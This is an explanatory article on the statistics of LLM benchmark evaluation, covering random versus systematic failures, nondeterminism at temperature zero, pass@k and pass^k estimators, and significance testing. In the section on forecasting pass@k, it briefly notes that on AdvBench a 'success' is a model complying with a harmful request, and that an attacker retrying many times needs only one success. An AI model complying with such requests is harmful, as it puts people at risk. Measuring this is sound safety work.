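# Separating model randomness from systematic failure in LLM evaluations with repeated trials, pass@k and overlaps of passed test cases

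## Test cases, repeated trials and where the randomness comes from

Researchers and developers measure large language models (LLMs) with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks, each with a rule that marks an attempt as a pass or a fail. The score is the share of attempts that pass. A model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next even though nothing has changed. A new prompt that scores two points higher than the old one may therefore be better, or may have scored higher by chance. Similarly, a model that fails a task once may be unable to do it, or may get it right four times in five.

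Evaluators repeat measurements to learn whether a difference between methods is real, meaning it would survive if both ran again many times, and whether a failure on a given case is persistent, meaning it would recur on every further attempt. They have far less evidence for the second question, because a comparison of methods can pool hundreds of cases, while a judgment about a single case can draw only on the attempts at that case, often between three and ten.

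### Cases, trials and success probabilities

A *test case* is one task or question with its pass rule. A *method* is the model, prompt, training procedure or agent program (software that lets a model call tools and act over many steps) that the evaluator compares with others. A *trial* is one independent attempt by a method at one test case, and a *run* is one pass through the whole benchmark, with one trial per case. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" and "trial" in these senses, but many papers call a single attempt a run.

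The *success probability* is the share of trials that a method would pass on a given case if it could be run without limit. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) use a two-level model in *Beyond the Singular*, in which case *i* has a success probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and each trial on it passes independently with that probability. Evaluators observe only the passes and failures, not *p<sub>i</sub>* itself. The average of *p<sub>i</sub>* over all the cases is the expected score of a run, which the literature calls pass@1. The success probability depends on both the case and the method, so a different prompt or temperature can change it.

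A *random failure* is a failed trial on a case that the method passes in a fair share of trials. A *systematic failure* is a failure on a case where the method's success probability is zero or close to zero, so the failure persists when the evaluator repeats the case. These are two ends of a scale with no natural boundary between them. A method with a success probability of 0.9 fails one trial in ten, and few people would look for a cause in the case. At 0.02 it fails 49 times in 50, and for most purposes it cannot do the task. Where to draw the boundary depends on what the evaluator wants to do about the failure.

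Models answer many questions correctly on some trials but not on others. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from each of four open models from 2024, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, most success probabilities were near 0 or 1. On three benchmarks that demand more reasoning or closer attention to instructions, they spread across the whole range. The largest model was the most consistent. A current model's success probabilities on the same questions would probably be closer to 0 or 1, but evaluators have also moved on to harder questions.

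### When the fault lies in the test

A model's success probability on a test case can be near zero because the model lacks an ability, because the answer key is wrong, or because the test checks for something the task didn't specify. Repeated trials alone can't distinguish these causes, since all three can produce consistent failures.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks built from real bug reports and feature requests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another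 name fails. A model may still occasionally guess the name, so a broken test can produce a low but nonzero success probability and be mistaken for a valid but hard task that the model sometimes solves.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement, were also broken. Some of those tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes on every repeat.

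Anthropic advises that, for frontier models, a 0% pass rate over many trials is more often a sign of a broken task than of an incapable agent. The history of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, supports this. Version 2.1 (2026) repaired 28 of 89 tasks, and afterwards every task had been solved by at least one system, including several that none had solved before. The split was more even on GSM8K, a simpler benchmark. Zhang and colleagues picked out 18 GSM8K questions that a model almost never got right, although its answers largely agreed with one another. After reading the questions, they judged 8 of the 18 (44.4%) mislabeled or ambiguous. The other ten look like real failures of the model.

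### Sampling

The most familiar source of randomness is deliberate. An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score *z<sub>i</sub>* for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*). The *temperature* *T* is a setting that flattens the probabilities when high and concentrates them on the top token when low. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Once two attempts at a math problem draw different tokens, the model is continuing different texts, so the attempts can diverge in the first sentence and reach different answers.

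### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, which is called *greedy decoding*. Answers still vary between runs because of rounding, although in theory the prompt alone determines the answer. Many evaluators have relied on that theory and treated one run at temperature zero as enough.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. An LLM adds up very long lists of numbers for every token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation for why the order varies, which is that the many parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable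 sequence.

Horace He corrected that account in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives results that are identical to the last bit, so the threads cannot be the cause. The variation comes from changes in *batch size*. A server processes many users' requests together, and its routines split long sums differently for small and large batches. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment.

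The resulting errors are tiny and matter only when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration. In another, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have", and the two answers differed from that word on.

Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 completions of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are acceptable. The experiment shows that wording varies at temperature zero, but not that scores do, because it had no rule for deciding whether a completion passed.

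The evidence for scores comes from Yuan and colleagues, who ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the results for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. BF16 is a commonly used 16-bit number format, and FP32 is a 32-bit format with much finer rounding.

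| Variation across 12 configurations, greedy decoding | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of score, AIME'24 (30 competition problems) | 9.15 points | 0 |
| Standard deviation of score, MATH500 (500 problems) | 1.04 points | 0.12 points |
| Standard deviation of answer length, AIME'24 | 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| MATH500 answers whose text diverged | over 90% | 2.2% |

The 9-point standard deviation has become the best-known number in this literature, but it amounts to fewer than three problems, since the test has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. On MATH500, nearly every text diverged, yet the score moved by about a point, partly because many different texts reach the same answer and partly because answers that changed from wrong to right offset those that changed from right to wrong. The two models in the study without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points even on AIME'24.

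Engineers can remove this variation by using FP32, but that doubles memory use and computing time. Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical, but a separate timing test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used inference program, adopted the approach. Results can still differ between GPU architectures, a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tries to solve.

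Perfect determinism would help with debugging, but it would not answer either of the evaluator's questions. A case that the model passes half the time under sampling would always pass or always fail, and the result would not show that the model is inconsistent on it. Greedy decoding can also change the score, so it is better thought of as a different method than as a less noisy measurement of the same one. For Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues measured 24.8% with greedy decoding on one reasoning benchmark, against an average of 29.0% over 50 sampled answers. On an instruction-following benchmark, greedy decoding scored 74.5% and sampling averaged 71.1%.

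Evaluators of some commercial models can no longer change the temperature, so they have to accept sampled outputs. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error when a request sets a temperature other than the default.

### Agents, tools and timing

Agents add further sources of variation, and more steps over which a small difference can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two attempts by one agent, at temperature zero, to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the agent proposed to search for the class in one attempt and to check the source code in the other. In the first attempt, it looked inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and passed. Two transcripts are not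 enough to prove that the different wording caused the different outcome, since nobody restarted the agent many times from token 94. Still, the pattern fits the wider data, in which unchanged agents' scores differed by several points between runs.

The computing resources available to an agent also affect its results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment with one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Under the strictest setting, the system killed an agent's container (its isolated working environment) as soon as it exceeded its allotted memory, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. With no cap, errors affected 0.5% of tasks and the score was 6 points higher. Part of this difference is random, as when a momentary spike in memory use ends an attempt that was going well. The rest comes from a change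 in the success probabilities themselves. In one task, some models begin by installing a large set of statistics packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they have written any of the solution. This failure is systematic under that limit but may disappear with more memory.

Time limits and external conditions have a similar effect. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and with that limit frontier models rarely or never run out of time. Terminal-Bench also found that external software or web resources had changed for nine Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks since the benchmark was built. Anthropic noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, though it did not measure the effect. If so, ten trials run within one busy hour are not quite independent, because any problems in that hour can affect them all, and their results will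 agree more than those of ten trials run on ten different days.

### An example with 300 cases

In an invented benchmark of 300 cases, method A always passes 60, passes each of another 120 half the time, and never passes the remaining 120. Method B is the same, except that it always passes 12 of the 120 cases that A never passes.

| Success probability | Cases under method A | Cases under method B |
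|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 120 |
| 0 | 120 | 108 |
| **Expected score** | **40%** | **44%** |

B's true gain is 4 points, but a single run may not show it. For either method, only the 120 coin-flip cases vary. Each contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 30, so the standard deviation is √30, or about 5.5 cases (1.8 points). About 95% of A's runs will score between 36.5% and 43.5%. A score of 42% would be unremarkable for either method.

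In real benchmarks, success probabilities also take every value in between. But in the example we know the true success probability of each case, and most of this information can't be recovered from a single run. On average, A fails 180 cases per run, of which 120 are systematic failures and 60 are coin flips that came up wrong, and the table of results doesn't distinguish between them.

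## What pass@k and pass^k estimate, and what few samples do to them

When an evaluator runs every case several times, each case has a count of passes instead of a single pass or fail. The average pass rate over all the trials estimates pass@1. Two other measures describe how a method behaves over repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* trials passes, averaged over the test cases. *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* trials pass, again averaged over the cases. On a case with success probability *p*, *k* independent trials all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and all pass with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. For that case, therefore:

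pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>  and  pass^k = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

Retrying fixes random failures but not systematic ones. If pass@k is far above pass@1, many of the method's failures are random. If the two are close, most failures are systematic, at least over *k* attempts.

### Where the measures come from

pass@k goes back to a system for turning pseudocode into C++ programs, which Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues described in *SPoC* (2019). The system generated up to 100 candidate translations of each line and combined them into whole programs, starting with the most probable combination. Its score was the "success rate at *B*", the share of problems it solved within a budget of *B* trials, where a trial meant compiling one program and running it on a set of public tests. A budget of 100 trials raised the success rate from 25.6% to 44.7%.

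Those trials were not independent, because the system skipped programs it had already tried, and some versions used the compiler's error messages to decide what to try next. The system had to submit a single final program, which also had to pass hidden tests.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave pass@k its present form. The paper introduced Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues sampled many independent answers to each problem and counted it as solved if any of *k* answers passed its tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. On one problem, the model's success probability was 0.005. A single trial on that problem nearly always fails, but the chance that at least one of 100 trials passes is 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>,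 or 39%.

To benefit from that, somebody has to recognize the correct answer among the 100. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of a method in which an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best of k answers. They tested a version of Codex that had extra training on stand-alone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, 44.5% when it generated 100 samples and submitted the one with the highest average token probability, and 77.5% when the oracle picked from the 100.

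The best temperature also depended on *k*. For one smaller model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied answers help when only one has to be right. Since temperature changes the success probabilities, pass@1 and pass@100 scores that were each measured at their best temperature come from two different methods.

pass^k comes from customer service, where retrying is rarely an option. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested agents that handle requests such as returning an order or changing a flight. A second language model plays the customer, so the conversation differs from trial to trial even though the request is the same. GPT-4o, then a leading model, passed about 61% of trials on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

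This drop would have been larger if every task had had a success probability of 0.61, because pass^8 would then have been 0.61<sup>8</sup>, or about 2%. The agent must have passed a good share of the tasks almost every time and been unreliable on the others.

### Equal averages, different behavior

In the invented benchmark of 300 cases, method A always passes 60 cases, passes 120 half the time and never passes the remaining 120. A case that A passes half the time has a 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 0.875 probability of passing at least once in three trials, so pass@3 is (60 + 120 × 0.875)/300, or 55%. Its probability of passing all three trials is 0.125, so pass^3 is (60 + 120 × 0.125)/300, or 25%. As *k* grows, pass@k rises towards 60%, the share of cases that A can pass at all, and pass^k falls towards 20%, the share that it always passes.

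The table adds two more methods with the same pass@1. C always passes 120 of the cases and never passes the other 180. D has a success probability of 0.4 on every case.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass@k for very large *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (mixed) | 40% | 55% | 25% | 60% |
| C (always or never) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| D (0.4 on every case) | 40% | 78.4% | 6.4% | 100% |

All of C's failures are systematic and all of D's are random. D is the best choice if something can check the answers and the user can retry, and C is the best if a task has to work every time. For a given pass@1, pass@k is highest and pass^k is lowest when the success probabilities are all equal. As the probabilities spread out towards 0 and 1, pass@k falls and pass^k rises.

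Real systems lie between C and D. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) presents XiangqiBench, a set of 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the model can force checkmate but must play out the win against a chess engine. Each of 12 models had three trials per position. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 22.1% of its games. It won at least once on 46 positions (a pass@3 of 38.7%) and all three times on 7 (a pass^3 of 5.9%). If its success probability had been 0.221 on every position, pass@3 would have been 52.7% and pass^3 1.1%. Its wins were therefore concentrated on some positions, but it was far from consistent even on those.

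Two weaker models in the same study show the same contrast as C and D on a smaller scale. Seed 2.0 Pro and Mistral Large 3 each won 3 of 357 games. Seed won one game on each of three positions, while Mistral won all three games on a single position.

### Estimating pass@k from n trials

The evaluator doesn't know *p*, only that a case passed *c* times in *n* trials. The most direct estimate of pass@k would be to take *k* of those trials and see whether any of them passed. That gives either 0 or 1, and the answer can depend on which *k* trials the evaluator happened to take. Averaging over every possible choice removes this dependence. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures. The average is therefore:

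estimated pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If fewer than *k* trials failed, every choice includes a pass and the estimate is 1.

The estimator is *unbiased*, which means that if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would average 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Because the trials are independent, any *k* of them chosen without looking at the results all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The share of sets of *k* trials that contain only failures therefore averages (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> too. This holds even though the sets overlap, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on whether its parts are independent. Chen and colleagues prove the same result by summing over all possible values of *c*.

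Suppose a case passes 3 of 10 trials and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five trials, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. With hundreds of trials these counts become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so evaluators calculate the all-failure share, here 21/252, as a product of fractions instead. In this example the product is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 0.083.

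The *plug-in* estimate of pass@k substitutes the observed pass rate *c*/*n* into the definition, giving 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>. In the example, this is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 0.832. The estimate is too low on average because it amounts to drawing five trials from the ten with replacement, so a single failure can be counted several times as if it were several new failures.

If a case's true success probability is 0.3, its true pass@5 is 0.832. Averaged over all the possible pass counts in ten samples, weighted by their probability, the unbiased estimator gives 0.832 and the plug-in gives 0.760. The plug-in is right and the unbiased estimator is wrong in the example because the case passed exactly three times in ten, which won't always happen.

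On a single case this bias hardly matters, because both estimates have a standard deviation of more than 0.2. But over 300 such cases, the noise in the average shrinks to a little over 1 percentage point, while the plug-in estimate is still 7 points too low. Chen and colleagues found that the gap did not fully close even when *n* was more than five times *k*. Since the bias shrinks as *n* grows, a method can look better just because its developers ran it more often.

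The plug-in estimator's real fault is bias. Chen and colleagues note that the unbiased estimator can have slightly more variance when there are few trials. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, instead rejects the plug-in estimator for having "excessive variance", but its rule of running at least 2*k* trials is still sensible.

For pass^k, the same argument applies to sets that contain only passes, as Yao and colleagues set out:

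estimated pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

With 7 passes in 10 trials and *k* = 5, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is 21/252, or 0.083. The plug-in estimate (*c*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup> is 0.168, and it is too high on average. If the true success probability is 0.7, the true pass^5 is 0.168, but the plug-in averages 0.240. An evaluator who uses plug-ins for both metrics will therefore, on average, underestimate the benefit of retries and overestimate reliability.

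Evaluators also have to apply these formulas to each case separately and average the results, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Computing pass@3 from method A's overall pass rate of 40% instead would give 78.4%, which is the value for D.

Every formula here assumes independent trials. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes a more basic mistake, which is setting *n* to the number of tests a single program has to pass instead of the number of attempts at writing the program.

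### How precise the estimates are

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. When *n* equals *k*, there is only one set of *k* trials to choose, so each case contributes either 0 or 1. A case that passed once in three trials counts as 1 towards pass@3, the same as a case that always passes.

Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact formula for the variance of the estimator of pass^k on one case:

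variance = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *w<sub>r</sub>* (*p*<sup>2*k*−*r*</sup> − *p*<sup>2*k*</sup>), with *r* running from 1 to *k*

The estimator is an average over sets of *k* trials, and the more trials two sets share, the more correlated their results are. The weight *w<sub>r</sub>* is the probability that two sets drawn at random share exactly *r* trials. If *n* is much larger than *k*, two sets seldom share many trials, so the variance is small. If *n* equals *k*, they share all of them, and the formula reduces to *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>), the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* in the formula gives the variance for pass@k.

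For one of method A's coin-flip cases, the estimate of pass@3 has a standard deviation of 0.33 with three trials and 0.13 with ten. The average over the whole benchmark has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points with three trials per case and 0.5 with ten. Three trials per case are therefore enough for a reasonable estimate of pass@3 on this 300-case benchmark, but too few to estimate it well for any one case.

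Before such formulas were available, evaluators had no simple way to put error bars on pass@k. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) could not say how best to build an interval of the usual kind, which relies on the central limit theorem, and suggested a Bayesian model instead. The exact formula fills most of this gap, but it requires *p*, which the evaluator has to replace with *c*/*n*. If a case passed in none of its trials or in all of them, the estimated error is then zero, as though three failures had proved that the method can never pass. (How large *p* could still be after a run of failures is a question for the test of systematic failure.)

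### Why k cannot exceed n without further assumptions

Suppose one method has a 50% chance of passing each case, and another always passes the same half of the cases. In a single run, both score about 50%, so we can't distinguish them. But pass@2 is 75% for the first and 50% for the second.

The same problem arises for any number of trials. With *n* trials, the probability of each possible outcome is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *n*. The expected value of any estimate computed from those outcomes is a weighted sum of these polynomials, so its degree is also at most *n*. Pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which has degree *k*, so it has no unbiased estimator when *k* is larger than *n*. Estimating pass@100 from ten trials therefore requires an assumption about how the success probabilities are distributed over the cases.

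Evaluators often assume that the cases' success probabilities follow a *beta distribution*, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. They find the parameters that best fit the observed pass counts and average 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> over the fitted curve. Statisticians call this kind of model *hierarchical* because each case has its own success probability, and these probabilities come from a common distribution. Estimates for cases with few trials can then also use the results of the other cases.

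Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested such extrapolations against real data. Earlier studies had recorded 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from three collections: competitive programming tasks, math problems and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. On AdvBench, a "success" means that the model complied. Kazdan and colleagues gave each forecasting method 10 to 10,000 of these attempts in total, spread over all the problems, and used it to predict pass@k for *k* from 100 to 10,000.

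The most common way to predict pass@k at large *k* is to plot it against *k* on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. This did badly, often predicting pass rates above 100%. The line can fit well at small *k* and still have the wrong slope at large *k*, and its points are not independent because they all come from the same trials. An earlier method fitted a beta distribution to problems binned by observed pass rate, and it consistently underestimated pass@k at large *k*. Fitting the distribution directly to the pass counts gave the most accurate predictions.

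Kazdan and colleagues also divided their attempts unevenly among the problems. Each new attempt went to the problem with the fewest successes so far, or to the least-tried of these if several were tied. For large *k*, pass@k depends mainly on how many problems have success probabilities near zero, and how near, because the model will almost certainly solve a problem at least once whether its success probability is 0.25 or 0.75. In simulations, this allocation was at least about as good as an even one, and much better when there were a few hard problems among many easy ones. On the real data, they could not separate its benefit from that of the better fit.

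A beta distribution gives no case a success probability of exactly zero, so it can't represent systematic failures, and pass@k under it always approaches 100% as k grows. Method A's pass@k stops at 60%. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tests hierarchical models on three programming benchmarks. One of the models adds *zero inflation*, a separate group of cases that the method never passes. That model was particularly informative where many success probabilities were close to zero.

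With only a few trials, however, we can't tell which model of the success probabilities is right. Chai and colleagues ran three trials per position and declined to estimate anything beyond *k* = 3, and their results show why this was wise. The table compares Gemini's results with two such models. One is a beta distribution with the same mean and spread as the data. The other assumes that Gemini wins half the time on 53 of the positions and never on the other 66.

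| | No wins | One win | Two wins | Three wins | Implied pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed positions | 73 | 20 | 19 | 7 | unknown |
| Half the time or never | 73 | 20 | 20 | 7 | 45% |
| Beta distribution | 71 | 25 | 14 | 9 | 82% |

The half-or-never model fits better, but with 119 positions the beta distribution's errors are small enough to be due to chance. The two models' predictions are close for three attempts but differ by a factor of almost two for 100. Under the half-or-never model, about seven of the 73 positions that Gemini never won are random failures and it would never win the rest, whereas under the beta distribution it would win all 73 given enough attempts.

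### Simulations of how many trials a ranking needs

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes ranking models by a Bayesian score instead of pass@k. The method starts from a *uniform prior*, which treats every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and updates it with the results. After *c* passes in *n* trials, a case's estimated success probability is (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the score is the average of these estimates across cases.

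For a fixed number of trials *n*, the Bayesian score ranks models in the same order as their average pass rate *a*, because the score is (*na* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which rises whenever *a* rises. Its practical advantage is that it comes with a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability, given the prior. Hariri and colleagues advise against naming a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

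With very few trials, the prior can distort the score itself. Applied to Gemini's three trials per position in XiangqiBench, the formula turns a pass rate of 22.1% into a score of 33.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 36% that excludes the observed rate. This happens because the uniform prior assigns a success probability of 0.2 to each of the 73 positions on which Gemini lost every time. The prior does not change the ranking, and Hariri and colleagues also show how to rescale the uncertainty for the plain average. A hierarchical model avoids the problem by estimating from the data how common it is for a model to have almost no chance of winning a position.

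One study compared ranking measures by simulating 11 models as sets of biased coins. Each model had known success probabilities on 30 questions, so the true ranking was known. The study generated 80 trials per question, compared the estimated ranking with the true one at each number of trials, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Rankings by average pass rate started closer to the true ranking than those by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8, and converged on it faster.

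Small differences still took many trials to detect. Two of the simulated models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 trials per question, their measured averages were in the right order 83.7% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence took about 199 trials on each of the 30 questions, or almost 6,000 answers from each model. The noise depends on the total number of answers, so with 300 questions of similar difficulty and the same gap, about 20 trials per question would be enough.

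Hariri and colleagues then collected 80 trials per question from real models on four sets of math competition problems. They resampled these trials to see how soon a ranking agrees with the one based on all 80. After ten trials, ranking by the average gave a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) above 0.9 on every set, so at most about one pair of models in 20 was in the wrong order. With 11 models, the ranking by average settled into exact agreement after a mean of 44.2 trials on one set and 27.1 on another, while the best version of pass@k took 69.5 and 48.5. With 20 models, the rankings from the worst resamples did not settle within 80 trials on any of the four sets.

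The comparison on real models is weaker evidence against pass@k than it looks, because the reference ranking was the ranking by average pass rate over 80 trials. A measure that estimates the average will reproduce that ranking sooner than one that estimates something else. If two models had the same relation as methods C and D, with C's average slightly higher, pass@k would correctly rank D first however many trials the evaluator ran, and this test would count that as a failure to converge. The coin simulation is better evidence because all the measures eventually reached the same ranking, so the slower ones were noisier.

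When there are only a few trials, results from an earlier version of the model can help. In the same simulations, which included eight simulated models and their slightly altered successors, starting from one to four old trials per question improved the ranking of the successors as long as there were no more than about five new trials. Starting from 8 or 16 old trials helped at first but made the ranking worse as new results came in, because the old results outweighed the new ones.

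### Few cases are as much of a problem as few trials

XiangqiBench also shows how scores vary with the number of cases when the number of trials is fixed. Chai and colleagues put their 119 positions in random order 1,000 times and recomputed the scores on the first 10, 20 and so on, always with three trials per position. In the middle 95% of the orderings, Gemini's pass@1 ranged from 3.3% to 43.3% with ten positions and from 19.7% to 24.3% with 100. pass^3 was the most sensitive to the number of positions. With ten positions, it was zero in half of the subsets, though Gemini had won all three games on 7 of the 119.

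The narrow range at 100 positions understates how much the score could vary on new positions, because any 100 of the 119 positions are nearly the whole set and must score close to the full result. For 119 new positions of the same kind, Gemini's results imply a standard error of about 2.9 points, or a 95% range of roughly 16% to 28%.

Running more trials of each case reduces the standard error only to a minimum set by the number of cases. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 cases and 20 trials of each, counting all 400 outcomes as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct standard error for performance on cases of this kind was 7.3 points, because there were only 20 different cases.

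### pass@k as a ranking measure

There is a strong case for dropping pass@k from rankings when users will take the first answer, because the average pass rate measures what they get and uses the trials more efficiently. pass@k is noisier, especially when *k* is close to *n*, and it credits a method with correct answers that nobody may be able to pick out. The exact formulas for its variance have since removed Hariri and colleagues' further objection that no closed formula existed.

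In some settings, though, only one of several attempts needs to succeed. A programmer with good tests can discard failed attempts, and so can a mathematician with a proof checker. The AdvBench forecasts concern the same quantity, but there a success is a harmful answer, and an attacker who can ask a thousand times needs only one. In these settings, a ranking by pass@1 may stabilize quickly and still put the wrong method first.

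The choice of *k* can change a conclusion. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 simulated business tasks. Training raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 points in each of five business areas. At *k* = 5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at *k* = 20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. This pattern is central to a dispute over what such training adds.

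The trained version is the better choice for single attempts, but there is little reason to prefer it when users can check the answers and make 20 attempts, at least on these tasks. Evaluators should therefore choose a ranking measure based on how many attempts users will make. Ranking by pass@k requires well over *k* trials per case and an error bar on the result. With three trials per case, pass@3 and pass^3 help show how consistent a method is across a large benchmark, but pass@1 is the safer basis for a ranking.

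## Testing whether two methods really differ

In the invented benchmark of 300 cases, method A has an expected score of 40% and method B 44%, but a single run of each can show no gap or a reversed one. To test whether a gap is real, evaluators divide the observed gap by its *standard error*, the standard deviation of the gap over many repetitions of the experiment, to get a *z-score*. If two methods are equally good, the z-score falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, and by convention a gap with a z-score outside that range is *significant*. The standard error depends on whether a repetition would change only the model's answers or the test cases as well.

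### Data noise and prediction noise

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the cases in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population. A method's score can then vary because another sample might have contained easier or harder cases, and because the method might have answered the same cases differently. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls variation from the choice of cases *data noise* and variation from the method's answers *prediction noise*.

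The two can be separated with a short derivation. The result of one trial on case *i* is its success probability *p<sub>i</sub>* plus a random deviation. The deviation averages zero on every case, whatever *p<sub>i</sub>* is, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

variance of one result = Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Var(*p*) is the spread of the success probabilities across cases. E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is the variance of a single pass-or-fail trial, averaged over the cases. If each case gets *K* independent trials, the random deviations partly cancel and their variance falls by a factor of *K*. The success probability of the case stays where it was. For a score over *N* cases:

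variance of the score = (Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/*K*) / *N*

More cases reduce both terms, but more trials per case reduce only the prediction variance. For method A, Var(*p*) is 0.14 and the prediction variance is 0.10. The standard error of its score is 2.8 points with one trial per case, and adding trials cannot bring it below 2.2 points.

Miller shows that setting the temperature to zero can turn prediction noise into data noise. Suppose a model's success probabilities on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. At temperature zero every success probability becomes 0 or 1, which raises the data variance to 1/4. The total is the same as before, but averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce any of it. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with its first token, evaluators can do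 better by reading off the probability of the correct token, which is equivalent to running unlimited trials.

### Pairing the cases

When two methods attempt the same cases, much of the data noise cancels, because a hard case tends to lower both scores. In a *paired comparison*, the evaluator takes the difference between the two methods' pass rates on each case and works with those differences. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between the two success probabilities on case *i*, and *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>B</sub> are the two prediction variances, then:

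standard error of the gap = √[(Var(*d*) + (*v*<sub>A</sub> + *v*<sub>B</sub>)/*K*) / *N*]

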